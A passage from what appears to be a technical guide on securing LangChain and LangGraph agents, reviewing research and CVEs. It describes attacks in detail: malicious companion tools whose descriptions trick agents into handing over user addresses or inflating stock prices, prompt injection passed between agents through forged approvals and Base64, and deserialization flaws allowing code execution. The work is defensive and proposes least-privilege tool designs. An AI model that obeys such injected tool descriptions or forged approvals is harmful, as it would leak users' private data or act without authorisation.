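In E3 the attacker supplied only text. An attacker may also supply a tool, since developers import bundles of tools from public collections. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies how a malicious tool can get an agent to run it alongside a legitimate one, then steal or falsify the legitimate tool's data.

The hostile tool's description presents it as a helper. LangChain's Yahoo Finance news tool expects a stock ticker, so Li and colleagues wrote `CompanyToTicker`, which is described as a way to look tickers up. GPT-4o-mini could already supply the tickers and use the news tool without help, but the agent still called `CompanyToTicker` first. Other hostile tools were described as ways to validate JSON or check a web address. The program can load the description from the attacker's server at startup, so a person who reviews the code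 beforehand may see only a harmless description.

Once it runs, the tool can harvest data by including that data in the description of its arguments. One example, presented as a location check before an airport search, describes its argument as the location plus the user's current address. If the address is somewhere in the conversation, the model fills it in. The tool can also pollute data by changing the next tool's input or the previous tool's output. A "validator" for financial data added 10% to stock prices. In another run, a polluted ticker changed a request about Netflix into one about Nike.

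To test this on real tools, Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord. For each tool, GPT-4o writes two hostile tools, one meant to run before it and one after. An agent then works through five tasks that need the real tool. If the agent uses a hostile tool in fewer than three of the five tasks, Chord can rewrite that tool's description and try again. Chord then tests harvesting and polluting, with five rounds each.

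Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from the repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, another agent framework, between October 2024 and March 2025. They could run 66 of them after excluding tools that needed paid accounts or elaborate setup.

| Source of the real tools | Tools tested | Agent ran the companion | Data harvested | Data polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
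| LlamaIndex | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Both | 66 | 50 | 48 | 45 |

The paper gives the totals as 75%, 72% and 68%. The 66 real tools were the targets, and the researchers made all the hostile ones, so these percentages aren't shares of tools that were malicious. They aren't shares of faulty tools either, because a tool that needs its input in an unusual format is easier for a hostile tool to attach to, yet may have no bug for its developer to fix.

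The standard for success was lenient, because an attack needed to work in only one of five rounds in either position. With ten chances, an attack that worked only 13% of the time would succeed at least once against about 75% of tools. Repeated chances don't explain the results for companions that ran first, since their median success rate against the hijacked tools was 100% in each framework. For companions that ran afterwards, the median was 60% for LangChain tools and 80% for LlamaIndex tools.

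Li and colleagues then tried four existing defences on ten of the hijacked tools. For companions that ran first, the hijacking rate was 77.8% without a defence and between 60.5% and 76.9% with one. Each figure comes from about 50 runs, so much of that difference could be chance. The harvesting rate was slightly higher with every defence than without one. According to Li and colleagues, these defences look for out-of-place text, whereas the hostile tools' output fits the task. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) also finds that defences against prompt injection transfer poorly to poisoned tool descriptions, which can steer an agent even if it never calls the poisoned tool.

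It's harder to know how current models would do. In tests of the LangChain companions meant to run first, hijacking succeeded 75.2% of the time with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% with Llama-4-Scout 17B. Li and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning are more exposed because they better understand how the tools depend on each other. But Chord used GPT-4o to write and test the companions, which may have favoured attacks on that model. All three models are also now old.

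These experiments also predate LangChain 1.x, where a hostile tool might not need to ask for data through an argument. It could declare the `runtime` parameter and read the whole conversation directly, and code running inside the application can often read much more. The argument technique matters most when the tool runs on someone else's server and receives only its arguments.

Suppose the developer of the office assistant adds a sixth tool from such a server. The tool is advertised as checking email addresses before sending, and it takes the draft message as input "for context". This raises the number of pairs from 20 to 30, but the only new connection that matters is the one that lets the text of `budget.txt` leave through the address checker before the person who approves emails has seen anything.

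### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

A common rule of thumb is that one agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to content that outsiders can write, and a channel to the outside. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. To steal data by indirect injection, an attacker needs something to steal, somewhere to put the instruction, and a way to get the data out, so removing any one of these prevents that kind of theft.

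The office assistant breaks the rule with just two tools, because `read_file` provides both the private data and the outsider's text. The developer could remove `send_email` and close the shared folder to outsiders, or use a separate assistant for files that outsiders edit.

Applying the rule requires recognising which channels send data out, and some of them seem only to read it. A tool that fetches a web page sends the address to the page's server, and the address can contain stolen text. The assistant's reply is also an outward channel if the chat window automatically loads images from addresses in it. Any argument passed to a tool on another company's server is an outward channel too.

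As an exception to the rule, an agent can have all three properties at a tolerable risk if code closes the route between them. For example, if `send_email` takes no recipient argument and always writes to the logged-in manager, the contractor can't redirect the message but can still affect what the manager reads. A developer could instead require a person to approve each new recipient, or apply an information-flow rule that disables sending once an outsider's text has entered the thread.

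An agent that satisfies the rule can still do serious damage, such as deleting files or placing an order, without disclosing anything. The false stock prices in Li and colleagues' test required neither private data nor a way to send it out. Private data isn't limited to files, since a user's earlier messages may also be sensitive.

Developers can also easily follow the rule without getting the protection it is meant to provide. A developer might give one agent access to private files, another access to the web, and a third access to the mail account. If each agent's output becomes the next one's input, private data can still reach an outsider through the chain.

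### Orders that pass from one agent to another

Lazer and colleagues tested such handoffs in four experiments. The results were alike across the four frameworks except in E5:

| Experiment | What one component passes to the next | Result without a check at the handoff | Result with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | an instruction that a decoder recovered from Base64 | the executor created the file, though under the wrong name in LangChain | not tested |
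| E8 | a command that a planner wrote from a maintenance request | the command reached the executor, and a filter there blocked it | not tested |
| E11 | an order to read a protected file, extracted from a document | the next agent read the file and disclosed it | no access, no disclosure |
| E12 | a forged approval from a reviewer | the executor created a file | no file created |

#### A decoder with no privileges

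The decoder in E5 had very little privilege, since it couldn't open files or run commands. But the workflow automatically passed its output to an executor that could create files, and the executor treated the decoded text as part of its task. The attacker used the decoder only to produce text that the executor would act on.

In LangGraph, this would be a fixed edge between two nodes, which doesn't restrict what instructions the text in the state can contain. Giving each node its own set of tools is generally good practice, but it doesn't help if the node with the powerful tool follows instructions from the node without one. Base64 also makes filtering harder, because a filter that inspects the message before decoding would probably find only letters and digits.

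Lazer and colleagues scored the LangChain result as a partial success because a decoding error had changed the file's name. This makes little difference to security, since the name changed only by chance and the executor still ran a tool that nobody had authorised.

#### A command blocked just before execution

E8 splits the work between a planner, which may only read a maintenance request, and an executor, which can run shell commands. The planner writes an instruction in free text, and nothing checks it before the executor receives it. Lazer and colleagues tested two requests. The first asked for a remote maintenance session and led to a harmless command for SSH, a standard program for logging in to another machine. The executor ran it in a simulated shell. The second explicitly asked for an outbound interactive shell and led to a reverse shell command, which makes a computer connect to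 an attacker's machine and accept commands from it. The executor received this command, but a filter recognised the pattern and blocked it.

Separating the planner from the executor did not stop this attack, because the planner had no shell but could write the command for a component that had one. The filter worked in this test, but a filter for known patterns has the same weakness as the list of forbidden constructs in `PALChain`. It also doesn't address authority, since a login to the wrong machine could be an ordinary SSH command with no suspicious wording.

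#### Forged orders and approvals

In E11, where a project summary contained a hidden order, the downstream agent in all four frameworks read the protected file when there was no check, and put the secret in its final report. The agents that read a secret file in E1 and E2 didn't disclose it in their replies. The handoff may have mattered, since the second agent in E11 was assigned to disclose the secret by another agent, with a claim of administrative authority. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways too.

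The protected version of E11 adds an authorization stage that checks whether the originating agent may delegate the action. If not, the stage removes the action and the file path from the handoff. The application also denies the downstream agent the file-reading tool or replaces that agent with one that doesn't have the tool. Together, these measures stopped the attack in every framework, but the test doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone. Developers should probably use both, because restricting the tool still works if the authorization stage lets something through.

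In E12, an outside attacker forges an identity in a message that the system explicitly marks as untrusted. The message contains an invented approval from a trusted reviewer, a request number, an authorization level and an instruction to skip verification. In the unprotected version, the executor relied on these claims and created the attacker's file in all four frameworks. Lazer and colleagues built that version to accept claims in text, so its failure shows how the attack works but not how common the mistake is.

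In the protected version, a separate reviewer examines each request and produces a record with the approved action, the output filename, the request's identifier and some verification data. A coordinator checks these fields before the executor can act. The coordinator rejected the forged requests. The tests also included benign controls to check that real approvals still went through.

This protection depends on who can write the record. If it's an ordinary entry in the graph state, any node or client with write access to the state could presumably forge it, just as it could replace a message under the same ID. A framework's names for its components don't solve the problem. Lazer and colleagues point out that agent names and session IDs don't necessarily establish an authenticated identity. In LangGraph 1.1.10, the version they tested, the available identifiers are thread IDs and node or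 agent names, and a name such as `reviewer` is only a label that the developer gave to a function.

Human approval can fail at a handoff because each agent's screen may list only its own tools, so the person approving a step never sees the whole chain. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes this problem in a catalogue of threats that a generative model proposed and an expert reviewed, so it is plausible but has no measured rate.

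### Finding flaws that span several steps

Lazer and colleagues designed their handoffs as test cases. In released software, somebody first has to find the dangerous path, and a check of each function in isolation may miss it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, automate the search with a method that resembles the drawing of the office assistant:

1. AgentLens parses an agent's source code and settings and builds a graph of its components, with edges for calls, data flow and control flow.
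2. It marks components that have possible weaknesses, using public vulnerability databases and a scan by Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It also records existing safeguards, such as permission checks.
3. It searches for paths from a place where outside content can enter, such as an uploaded file, to a sensitive operation, such as a shell command. It then removes duplicates.
4. For each path, Claude Opus 4.6 writes an attack and spreads it over a conversation of up to five turns, because some operations become reachable only partway through a task.
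5. AgentLens runs the conversation against the real agent and checks whether a violation occurred. Security experts then review the findings by hand.

Lv and colleagues applied AgentLens to five open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It found 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, and 12 of the reported issues have CVE numbers. Audits averaged about 40 minutes per agent.

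One of the 12, CVE-2026-10175, is similar to E11 and affects a real product, Aider. In one of Aider's modes, an architect model plans a code change and passes the plan to an editor model, which carries it out. Lv and colleagues found that instructions in an attacker's README file could pass through this handoff and affect the generated code. In version 0.86.3, the call to the editor also turns off a step that, according to their analysis, would have validated the architect's output.

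Some of the 44 flaws involve only one weakness. The paths contained an average of 3.83 weak components in Goose, 2.53 in Aider, 1.06 in Cline, and exactly 1 in MetaGPT. The 14 vulnerabilities in Cline and MetaGPT therefore mostly involved a single weak component, though an attacker may still need several steps to reach it.

Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with two other analysers on Aider and on Langflow, a visual builder for AI applications. AgentFuzz, which tests agents with single prompts, found three vulnerabilities in Langflow and none in Aider. Agent Audit, which reads the code without running it, found none in Langflow and three in Aider. AgentLens found 11 in Langflow and eight in Aider. It found fewer vulnerabilities in Aider when the researchers removed any one of four parts: the graph, the weakness marks, the safeguard information or the multi-turn conversations.

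The number of flaws AgentLens misses is harder to establish. It found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.6 may have seen some of these in training, but without AgentLens it found at most two in any of three attempts, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the result. For the five coding agents, there is no complete list of flaws to compare against.

Some of the confirmed flaws also depend on what the user does. In CVE-2026-10177, a README file presents a cloud metadata address as a source of documentation. A cloud server uses this internal address to look up its own settings, which often include temporary credentials. Aider extracts the address, asks the user to confirm and requests it without checking where it leads. That makes Aider a confused deputy, since it can reach an address that the README's author probably can't. But in the test conversation, the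 user's message also asked Aider to fetch the address. An attacker who controls only the README would still have to get the user to ask for the page, or at least to approve the request.

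## Saved conversations loaded back as program objects

In the Aider test, a person had to approve the request to the internal address before the agent made it, but loading a saved conversation usually involves no approval. When the manager returns to a thread, LangGraph reads the latest checkpoint from storage and rebuilds the message list before the model or any tool runs. In several releases of LangChain and LangGraph, an attacker who controlled part of the saved data could use this step to read secrets or run code on the server.

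### Restoring data and constructing objects

Serialization converts what a program holds in memory into text or bytes that it can store, and deserialization converts them back. JSON, a common text format, can hold strings, numbers, lists and dictionaries, which are sets of named values. Loading plain JSON only restores data, so it does not run a command saved in a string.

A message list doesn't fit into plain JSON because a `HumanMessage` is an object, which Python builds by calling a class. To save one, a framework can record the name of the class and the arguments to call it with. Loading the record then works roughly like this:

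```python
def revive(saved):
    make = find(saved["class"])
    return make(**saved["arguments"])
```

The last line runs code, and the saved record determines which code runs and with what inputs. A record that names `HumanMessage` produces a message, but if `find` can return any function in Python's standard library, a record can also name one that runs a system command. Even a permitted class can be unsafe if creating an instance opens a file or a network connection.

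A safe loader therefore needs a short list of classes that `find` may return and a reliable way to distinguish the framework's own records from outside data that has the same form.

Agent frameworks make safe loading harder because the state they save includes a lot of outside data, such as model replies with the provider's metadata, web pages and tool artifacts. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the loader regardless of how the model responds, whereas false content in memory does harm only if it misleads a model.

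An attacker needs a place where the application keeps a nested dictionary as a dictionary, which limits who can attack. A paragraph in the contractor's status report is part of a string and stays one after loading, even if it looks like an object record.

### LangGrinch and the reserved `lc` key

LangChain marks its own object records with a reserved dictionary key, `lc`. The functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()` write these records, and `load()` and `loads()` turn them back into objects. In the flaw called LangGrinch (CVE-2025-68664), the writing functions didn't escape outside dictionaries that contained an `lc` key, meaning they didn't mark them as ordinary data. The loading functions therefore treated those dictionaries as LangChain records.

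GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), the project's advisory, gives the details. An attack goes through four steps:

1. The attacker gets a dictionary with the `lc` key into a field that preserves its structure, such as `additional_kwargs` or `response_metadata` in a model's reply. GitHub describes such reply fields as the most common route, because prompt injection can affect them.
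2. The application serializes the reply. The developer need not have called `dumps()`, because some LangChain features do it internally. These include `astream_log()` and version 1 of `astream_events()`, which report a run's progress, and `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, an older way to add conversation history.
3. The application loads the result, and the loader treats the attacker's dictionary as an object record.
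4. Depending on the record's type, the loader either builds an object or replaces the dictionary with the value of an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program.

Environment variables often hold API keys, the passwords that programs use with outside services. To save an object without its key, LangChain uses a special type of record that contains only the variable's name. By default, the loader used to replace this record with the variable's value.

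After step 4, the key is in the application's memory, but the attacker doesn't have it yet. GitHub's demonstration prints it on the same machine. A remote attacker would need the application to return that field, perhaps in a streamed reply, or would need to build an object that sends the key out. The demonstration starts from a dictionary written by hand, so it proves the flaw in the loader but doesn't show how often a model under prompt injection would produce the right structure.

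LangChain already limited the loader to classes in three of its own packages, so an attacker couldn't build just any Python object. But some of these classes make network calls or open files when the loader builds them. Others accept templates in Jinja2, a language for generating text, and these templates can run Python code.

OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-68664*, the fix adds the missing escape by wrapping an outside dictionary that has an `lc` key in a second dictionary, so the loader returns the contents as plain data.

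LangChain also changed three defaults, which would limit the damage if somebody found a way around the escape:

- `load()` no longer reads secrets from environment variables unless the developer turns this on.
- A new setting, `allowed_objects`, limits which classes it can build.
- Another new setting, `init_validator`, blocks Jinja2 templates.

#### Loading that was still too broad

Five months later, LangChain fixed two more problems. According to GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026), some of LangChain's older code called `load()` with `allowed_objects="all"`, which permits every class on LangChain's list. `dumps()` also failed to escape dictionaries written in a certain way. CVE-2026-44843 covers both problems and has a severity score of 8.2.

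The affected features include the three from step 2 above. An attacker could use `RunnableWithMessageHistory` to save a forged system message, so a client that should only be able to send user text could send text in the developer's role. In this case the loader, not the client's message list, assigns the false role.

According to GitHub, an application is exposed only if it accepts structured input from untrusted callers, doesn't reduce that input to a fixed form, keeps the nested structure in a run's inputs or outputs, and uses one of the three affected features. An application that converts each request to a plain string before calling LangChain is therefore unlikely to be exposed. LangChain is deprecating all three features.

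### A checkpoint that runs code when the thread resumes

LangGraph saves checkpoints with a separate serializer, `JsonPlusSerializer`, which normally uses a compact binary format called MessagePack (msgpack). When msgpack failed, the serializer fell back to a JSON format with a much less restricted loader. GitHub's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025) covers the resulting remote code execution (RCE) flaw, CVE-2025-64439.

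An attacker could make msgpack fail by putting a single unpaired surrogate, a Unicode code reserved for use in pairs, in a string. The JSON fallback then accepted object records that could name arbitrary functions, not only LangChain classes.

In GitHub's demonstration, the attacker's dictionary is part of the graph's input, and a node returns text containing a lone surrogate to simulate fetched text. LangGraph saves both during the first run. When the same thread later receives a harmless message, LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs the function named in the dictionary.

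This attack doesn't require access to the database, because the application saves the hostile data itself. The demonstration relies on a state with a dictionary field, which passes the attacker's structure through unchanged. The office assistant's state has only a message list, so an attacker would probably have to put the data in a structured part of a message, such as its metadata or a tool's artifact.

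Version 3.0.0 of the `langgraph-checkpoint` package limits these records to approved classes and deprecates saving in the JSON format. Applications that never save untrusted data were at little risk from the flaw, but an agent that reads outside files or web pages can't easily avoid saving such data.

### A fabricated checkpoint from a database query

In a later attack, the application loads a checkpoint it never saved. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) explains how two flaws combine to allow this. Yarden Porat, a researcher at the security company Check Point, also reported the missing escape in LangGrinch.

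The attack starts with `get_state_history()`, which returns a thread's earlier checkpoints. A caller can filter them by metadata, such as step number. If the application stores checkpoints in SQLite, the checkpointer translates this filter into SQL.

A filter consists of keys and values, such as `step` and `3`. LangGraph passed the values separately from the query, which is safe, but pasted the keys into the query's text. This allowed SQL injection, in which the database runs part of the input as a command. The flaw, CVE-2025-67644, leads to code execution as follows:

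1. The attacker sends a filter with SQL in one of its keys, and the application passes it to `get_state_history()`.
2. The injected SQL adds a row to the query's results. The attacker writes the contents of this row, which don't have to exist in any table.
3. The checkpointer takes the row for a saved checkpoint and sends its bytes to the msgpack loader.
4. The bytes name a Python module, a function in it and an argument. The loader imports the module and calls the function with that argument.

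Step 4 involves the other flaw, CVE-2026-28277. Msgpack lets developers define extra data types, and LangGraph had defined one for rebuilding Python objects but had not limited it to a list of permitted functions.

#### Who was exposed

According to GitHub's *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), the injection affects developers who run their own server with the SQLite checkpointer, let callers fetch checkpoint history, and let untrusted callers choose the filter keys. Control over the filter values alone doesn't make the injection possible. LangSmith Deployment, LangChain's hosted service, doesn't let customers install their own checkpointer, and Porat notes that it uses PostgreSQL rather than SQLite.

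These conditions are narrow, though a search page that lets users pick which field to search could meet the last one by accident. Check Point puts LangGraph's downloads at about 46.5 million a month, but that figure doesn't show how many servers met all the conditions. Check Point also notes that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so whether strangers can reach the history depends on the developer.

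GitHub's reasons for downplaying each flaw are weaker when the flaws are chained. According to its advisory on the SQL injection, users who can choose filter keys probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. But permission to read saved conversations gives them much less power than running code on the server would.

GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) calls the msgpack flaw a "post-exploitation" issue. The maintainers reason that an attacker must first be able to change stored checkpoints, which would already be a serious incident. Porat's attack, however, doesn't change the database, because the fabricated row exists only in the query's result. The maintainers also wrote that they knew of no practical attack on existing deployments. That was reasonable in March 2026 for servers with the December SQLite fix, which blocks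 Porat's attack, but not for servers without it.

#### What the msgpack fix leaves to the developer

LangGraph 1.0.10 lists CVE-2026-28277 as fixed, but by default it still rebuilds every type and only logs a warning for those the developer hasn't registered. To block unregistered types, the developer must set the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to `true` or pass an explicit list.

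In strict mode, LangGraph always permits a small set of types, such as dates and file paths. When it compiles a graph, it adds the common message classes and the types the developer declared for the state to this set. The office assistant declares only a message list, so strict mode should work there without further settings. Some checkpointers can't receive the list of permitted types, in which case LangGraph may skip the check and log a warning. A custom loading function can also bypass the check.

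### Later flaws in checkpoints and caches

On 11 June 2026, Porat wrote that the JSON path in LangGraph's loader did not lead to code execution. Five days later, OSV published *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), the record of CVE-2026-48775, another flaw in loading JSON checkpoints. PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), an advisory from the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, lists code execution as a possible result. LangGraph no longer needed the unsafe behaviour for new checkpoints, but the loader still accepted it in old ones. An attacker would need write access to stored checkpoints or another flaw that let them supply a false one.

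LangGraph can also cache a node's results to avoid running it again. Before version 4.0.0 of `langgraph-checkpoint`, the cache could fall back to pickle, a Python serialization format that by design can run code when data is loaded. GitLab's *LangGraph* (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-27794. It affects only applications whose developers enabled caching, which is off by default according to Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data*.

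Two flaws in the JavaScript edition expose other people's conversations but don't run code. The edition's checkpointer for Redis, another database, inserted filter keys and values directly into queries. Kodem's *CVE-2026-27022* explains that a caller could add an "or" condition to the query and receive checkpoints from every thread. Check Point describes Redis as part of the code-execution chain, but the vulnerability record describes only an access-control bypass.

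The MongoDB checkpointer had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-48121, which GCVE's *Langgraphjs* dates to August 2026. If an application forwarded a thread ID without checking its type, an attacker could send a query condition instead of a string, and MongoDB would then match checkpoints from other threads. Converting every ID to a string prevents this attack.

Press accounts don't always give the right version to install. The Hacker News lists the Redis flaw as fixed in 1.0.1, but OSV's *CVE-2026-27022* gives 1.0.2. The table follows the advisories and vulnerability records:

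| Flaw | Package | Affected versions | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664 (LangGrinch) | `langchain-core` | before 0.3.81, and 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2026-44843 | `langchain-core` | before 0.3.85, and 1.0.0 to 1.3.2 | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 |
| CVE-2025-64439 | `langgraph-checkpoint` | before 3.0.0 | 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` | up to 3.0.0 | 3.0.1 |
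| CVE-2026-27794 | `langgraph-checkpoint` | before 4.0.0 | 4.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | `langgraph` | up to 1.0.9 | 1.0.10 |
| CVE-2026-48775 | `langgraph-checkpoint` | up to 4.1.0 | 4.1.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis` | before 1.0.2 | 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-48121 | `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-mongodb` | up to 1.3.0 | 1.3.1 |

According to Porat's timeline, CVE-2026-28277 was fixed in `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1. This package is separate from `langgraph`, so a developer who manages the two separately should check both. The latest of the fixed versions of `langgraph-checkpoint` is 4.1.1.

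### Disclosed flaws and actual attacks

Nobody appears to have reported an attack that used the LangGraph chain. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the SQL injection as of 11 December 2025 (MITRE's *CVE-2025-67644*) or of the msgpack flaw as of 6 March 2026 (MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277*). Porat published the full method in June, after both assessments, so they can't show whether anyone has used it since.

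Attackers have targeted Langflow, the visual builder on which Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens. On 1 September, Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-0768, which lets someone without an account run Python code on the server. In October, *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical flaw of the same kind.

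Another Langflow flaw was an ordinary path traversal in the function that serves profile pictures. In versions before 1.7.1, a single request without a login could read any file the application could open, including the secret key that signs login tokens. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counts 275 internet addresses that sent matching requests between 19 and 31 August, but the count doesn't show how many of these attempts succeeded. CrowdSec advises operators to replace the key after upgrading, since an attacker who already has the old key could otherwise keep forging logins.

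By late August, CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited included six other Langflow flaws. This is good evidence that attackers look for servers that run AI agents, but weaker evidence that they target LangGraph. Langflow servers use the same URL paths, so an attacker can send the same request to thousands of them. LangGraph is a library that developers build into many different applications, so an attacker would first have to find one that exposes its checkpoint history.

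### What limits on tools cannot prevent

Suppose an attacker uses one of these flaws to run code inside the office assistant's process, the running program that contains the graph. The developer may have restricted `read_file` to the project folder and `send_email` to the logged-in manager, but the attacker's code doesn't have to call either function. It can open the payroll file directly if the process's account has permission to read it, and it can log in to the mail server with the password that `send_email` uses.

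An approval step doesn't help either, because it pauses the graph and the attacker's code runs outside the graph. The code may also leave no tool call in the message list, so a developer who examines only the checkpoints could miss the theft.

According to Check Point, such an attacker could obtain the agent's API keys, every saved conversation, customer data from connected systems, and access to the internal network. An attacker who takes a key can use it from another machine until someone revokes it. With LangGrinch, the attacker might obtain a key without running any code of their own.

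The choice of tools still affects which credentials the process needs. If the assistant doesn't need to send email, the developer can remove `send_email` from its tools. This protects against code running in the same process only if the developer also removes the mail password.

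## Giving each tool the least privilege its task needs

Removing `send_email` and its password from an assistant that never sends mail is a simple case of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) include the rule that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and mistakes as well as attacks, so it makes sense even for trusted programs.

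For an agent, the job is the current request. The office assistant may need to send mail for some requests, but not when the manager wants a summary in the chat window.

A sandbox usually sets the same limits for every request. If the office assistant's sandbox contains the project folder and a connection to the mail server, the contractor's attack can succeed inside the sandbox. A sandbox is still useful against hostile code running in the assistant's process, which narrow tools can't stop.

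An agent told to be careful can still use every tool it has. In E1 and E2, the agents were told not to use sensitive tools unnecessarily, but three of the four still read the secret file. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to reduce such choices with a system prompt that tells the model to prefer low-privilege tools, and with training that makes escalation a last resort. Either could make bad choices rarer, but the powerful tool remains available to the model.

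### Five dimensions of privilege

A developer can narrow the office assistant's privileges along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | A narrower choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which functions can this run call? | leave out `encode_text` and `write_report` |
| Arguments | Which values will the function accept? | only the reports attached to the request |
| Credentials | Whose account does the function use? | one with the manager's rights or fewer |
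| Duration | When does the permission end? | when the assistant has replied |
| Reversibility | Can somebody undo the effect? | save a draft for the manager to send |

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools a model can see as the agent's standing authority and proposes adding high-risk tools only when the task requires them. Permission for a whole tool may still be too coarse. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of `send_money(recipient, amount)`. Once a developer allows that tool, the model can choose any recipient, so the permission has to cover its arguments too.

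Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent can reach sensitive data beyond its intended permissions if it has no managed identity (an account the platform maintains for a program) and no role-based limits. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however it reasons. In LangGraph, the credential should be kept out of the whole process, not only the messages.

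How long a permission lasts is easy to overlook because each call can look fine on its own. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing individual calls from enforcing least privilege over a permission's lifetime. If the manager lets the assistant read `budget.txt` for one question on Monday and the permission stays with the thread, an injected instruction can make the assistant read the file on Friday, and a check on that call would pass because the permission is still valid.

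Whether an action can be undone depends on the outside system. `write_report` can save a new version instead of overwriting the old one, and the manager can delete a draft email. Returning to an earlier LangGraph checkpoint restores the graph state but doesn't recall a sent email.

### The office assistant with narrower tools

Suppose the original `read_file` can open 10,000 files and `send_email` accepts any address. The manager selects three status reports in the application and asks for a joint summary by email. With LangChain 1.x, the developer could replace the two tools like this:

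```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Request:
    requester: str
    reports: Mapping[str, str]     # label -> path in the project folder

@tool
def read_report(label: str, runtime: ToolRuntime[Request]) -> str:
    """Read one of the reports attached to this request."""
    path = runtime.context.reports.get(label)
    return read_checked(path) if path else "No report with that label."

@tool
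def reply_to_requester(body: str, runtime: ToolRuntime[Request]) -> str:
    """Email a plain-text reply to the person who made the request."""
    send_plain_text(runtime.context.requester, body)
    return "Reply sent."
```

`read_checked` stands for the earlier function that checks a path as it opens the file, and `send_plain_text` stands for the company's mail code. The application fills in `Request` from the login session and the manager's selection, and lists the three labels in the user message. The model can choose a label and write the body, but neither tool lets it set a path or an address.

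| Attack through these tools | Original tools | Narrower tools |
|---|---|---|
| read the payroll file | possible | blocked |
| email a report to an outsider | possible | blocked |
| email a colleague a fake order from the company's account | possible | blocked |
| give the manager a false summary | possible | possible |
| put a harmful link in the manager's email | possible | possible |
| send the manager hundreds of replies | possible | possible, unless the tool keeps count |

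The false summary is still possible because the task requires the model to summarise. If the contractor writes that the project is under budget and the model repeats it, the model has made only the tool calls the manager wanted. Restricting messages to a fixed recipient even helps the false claim reach its intended reader.

If the reply were in HTML, it could include an image whose address contains text from the other two reports. Loading the image automatically would leak that text, as can happen in a chat window. Plain text prevents the automatic loading, but a link could still leak the text if the manager clicked on it.

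This assumes the application prepares `Request` correctly. If the manager attaches `budget.txt` by mistake, `read_report` will open it. If the manager wants the summary only in the chat window, the run shouldn't have `reply_to_requester`.

### A limit on the loss from one action

Let P be the set of actions that the code permits, and L(a) the loss from action a. Whatever the model does, it can only cause an action in P, so the loss from a single action is at most

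max L(a), taken over all a in P.

Suppose, for illustration, that we rate the harm from leaking the payroll file at 100, from leaking a status report at 30 and from a false summary at 10. With the original tools, the worst harm is 100. If the narrower tools block both leaks, it's 10. This limit is the same whether the model follows 0.2% of injected instructions or all of them.

Removing some of a tool's permitted actions can't raise the maximum harm it can do, but may not lower it either. Cutting the tool's access from 10,000 files to three changes little if the payroll file is one of the three. The number of permitted actions is therefore a poor measure of risk.

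P also has to cover everything the code actually permits, including through bugs. For the simplest `read_file`, P contains every file the process can open, regardless of the docstring.

When the losses from n actions add up, the total is at most n times the maximum loss from one action. This bound can still be large because LangGraph's high default step limit allows many actions. The developer can keep n small by having `reply_to_requester` refuse a second reply to the same request.

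However, a sequence of actions can cause a much larger loss than the sum of the losses from each action alone. With the original tools, reading `budget.txt` and emailing an outsider may each be harmless, but together they can disclose everybody's pay. The developer therefore has to consider the loss from each permitted sequence, L(a₁, …, aₙ). The narrower tools help because reading a report and then replying only gives the manager text that the manager was already allowed to read.

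### Separate tool sets for separate nodes

LangChain's `ToolNode` takes its own list of tools, so a graph can contain several tool nodes with different powers:

```python
graph.add_node("reading", ToolNode([read_report, summarise_document]))
graph.add_node("replying", ToolNode([reply_to_requester]))
```

With suitable edges, the graph can finish reading before it enters the replying step, and enter that step only once. A call to `reply_to_requester` can't run in the reading node. This doesn't make the text safe. The decoder in E5 had no powerful tools either, yet its output led the next component to create a file.

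The list of tools given to `ToolNode` matters more for security than the list shown to the model. If a developer hides `send_email` from the model but leaves it in `ToolNode`, a forged message or a copied string may still trigger it. Langroid's `use=False` setting had this weakness. Removing the tool from both lists is safer.

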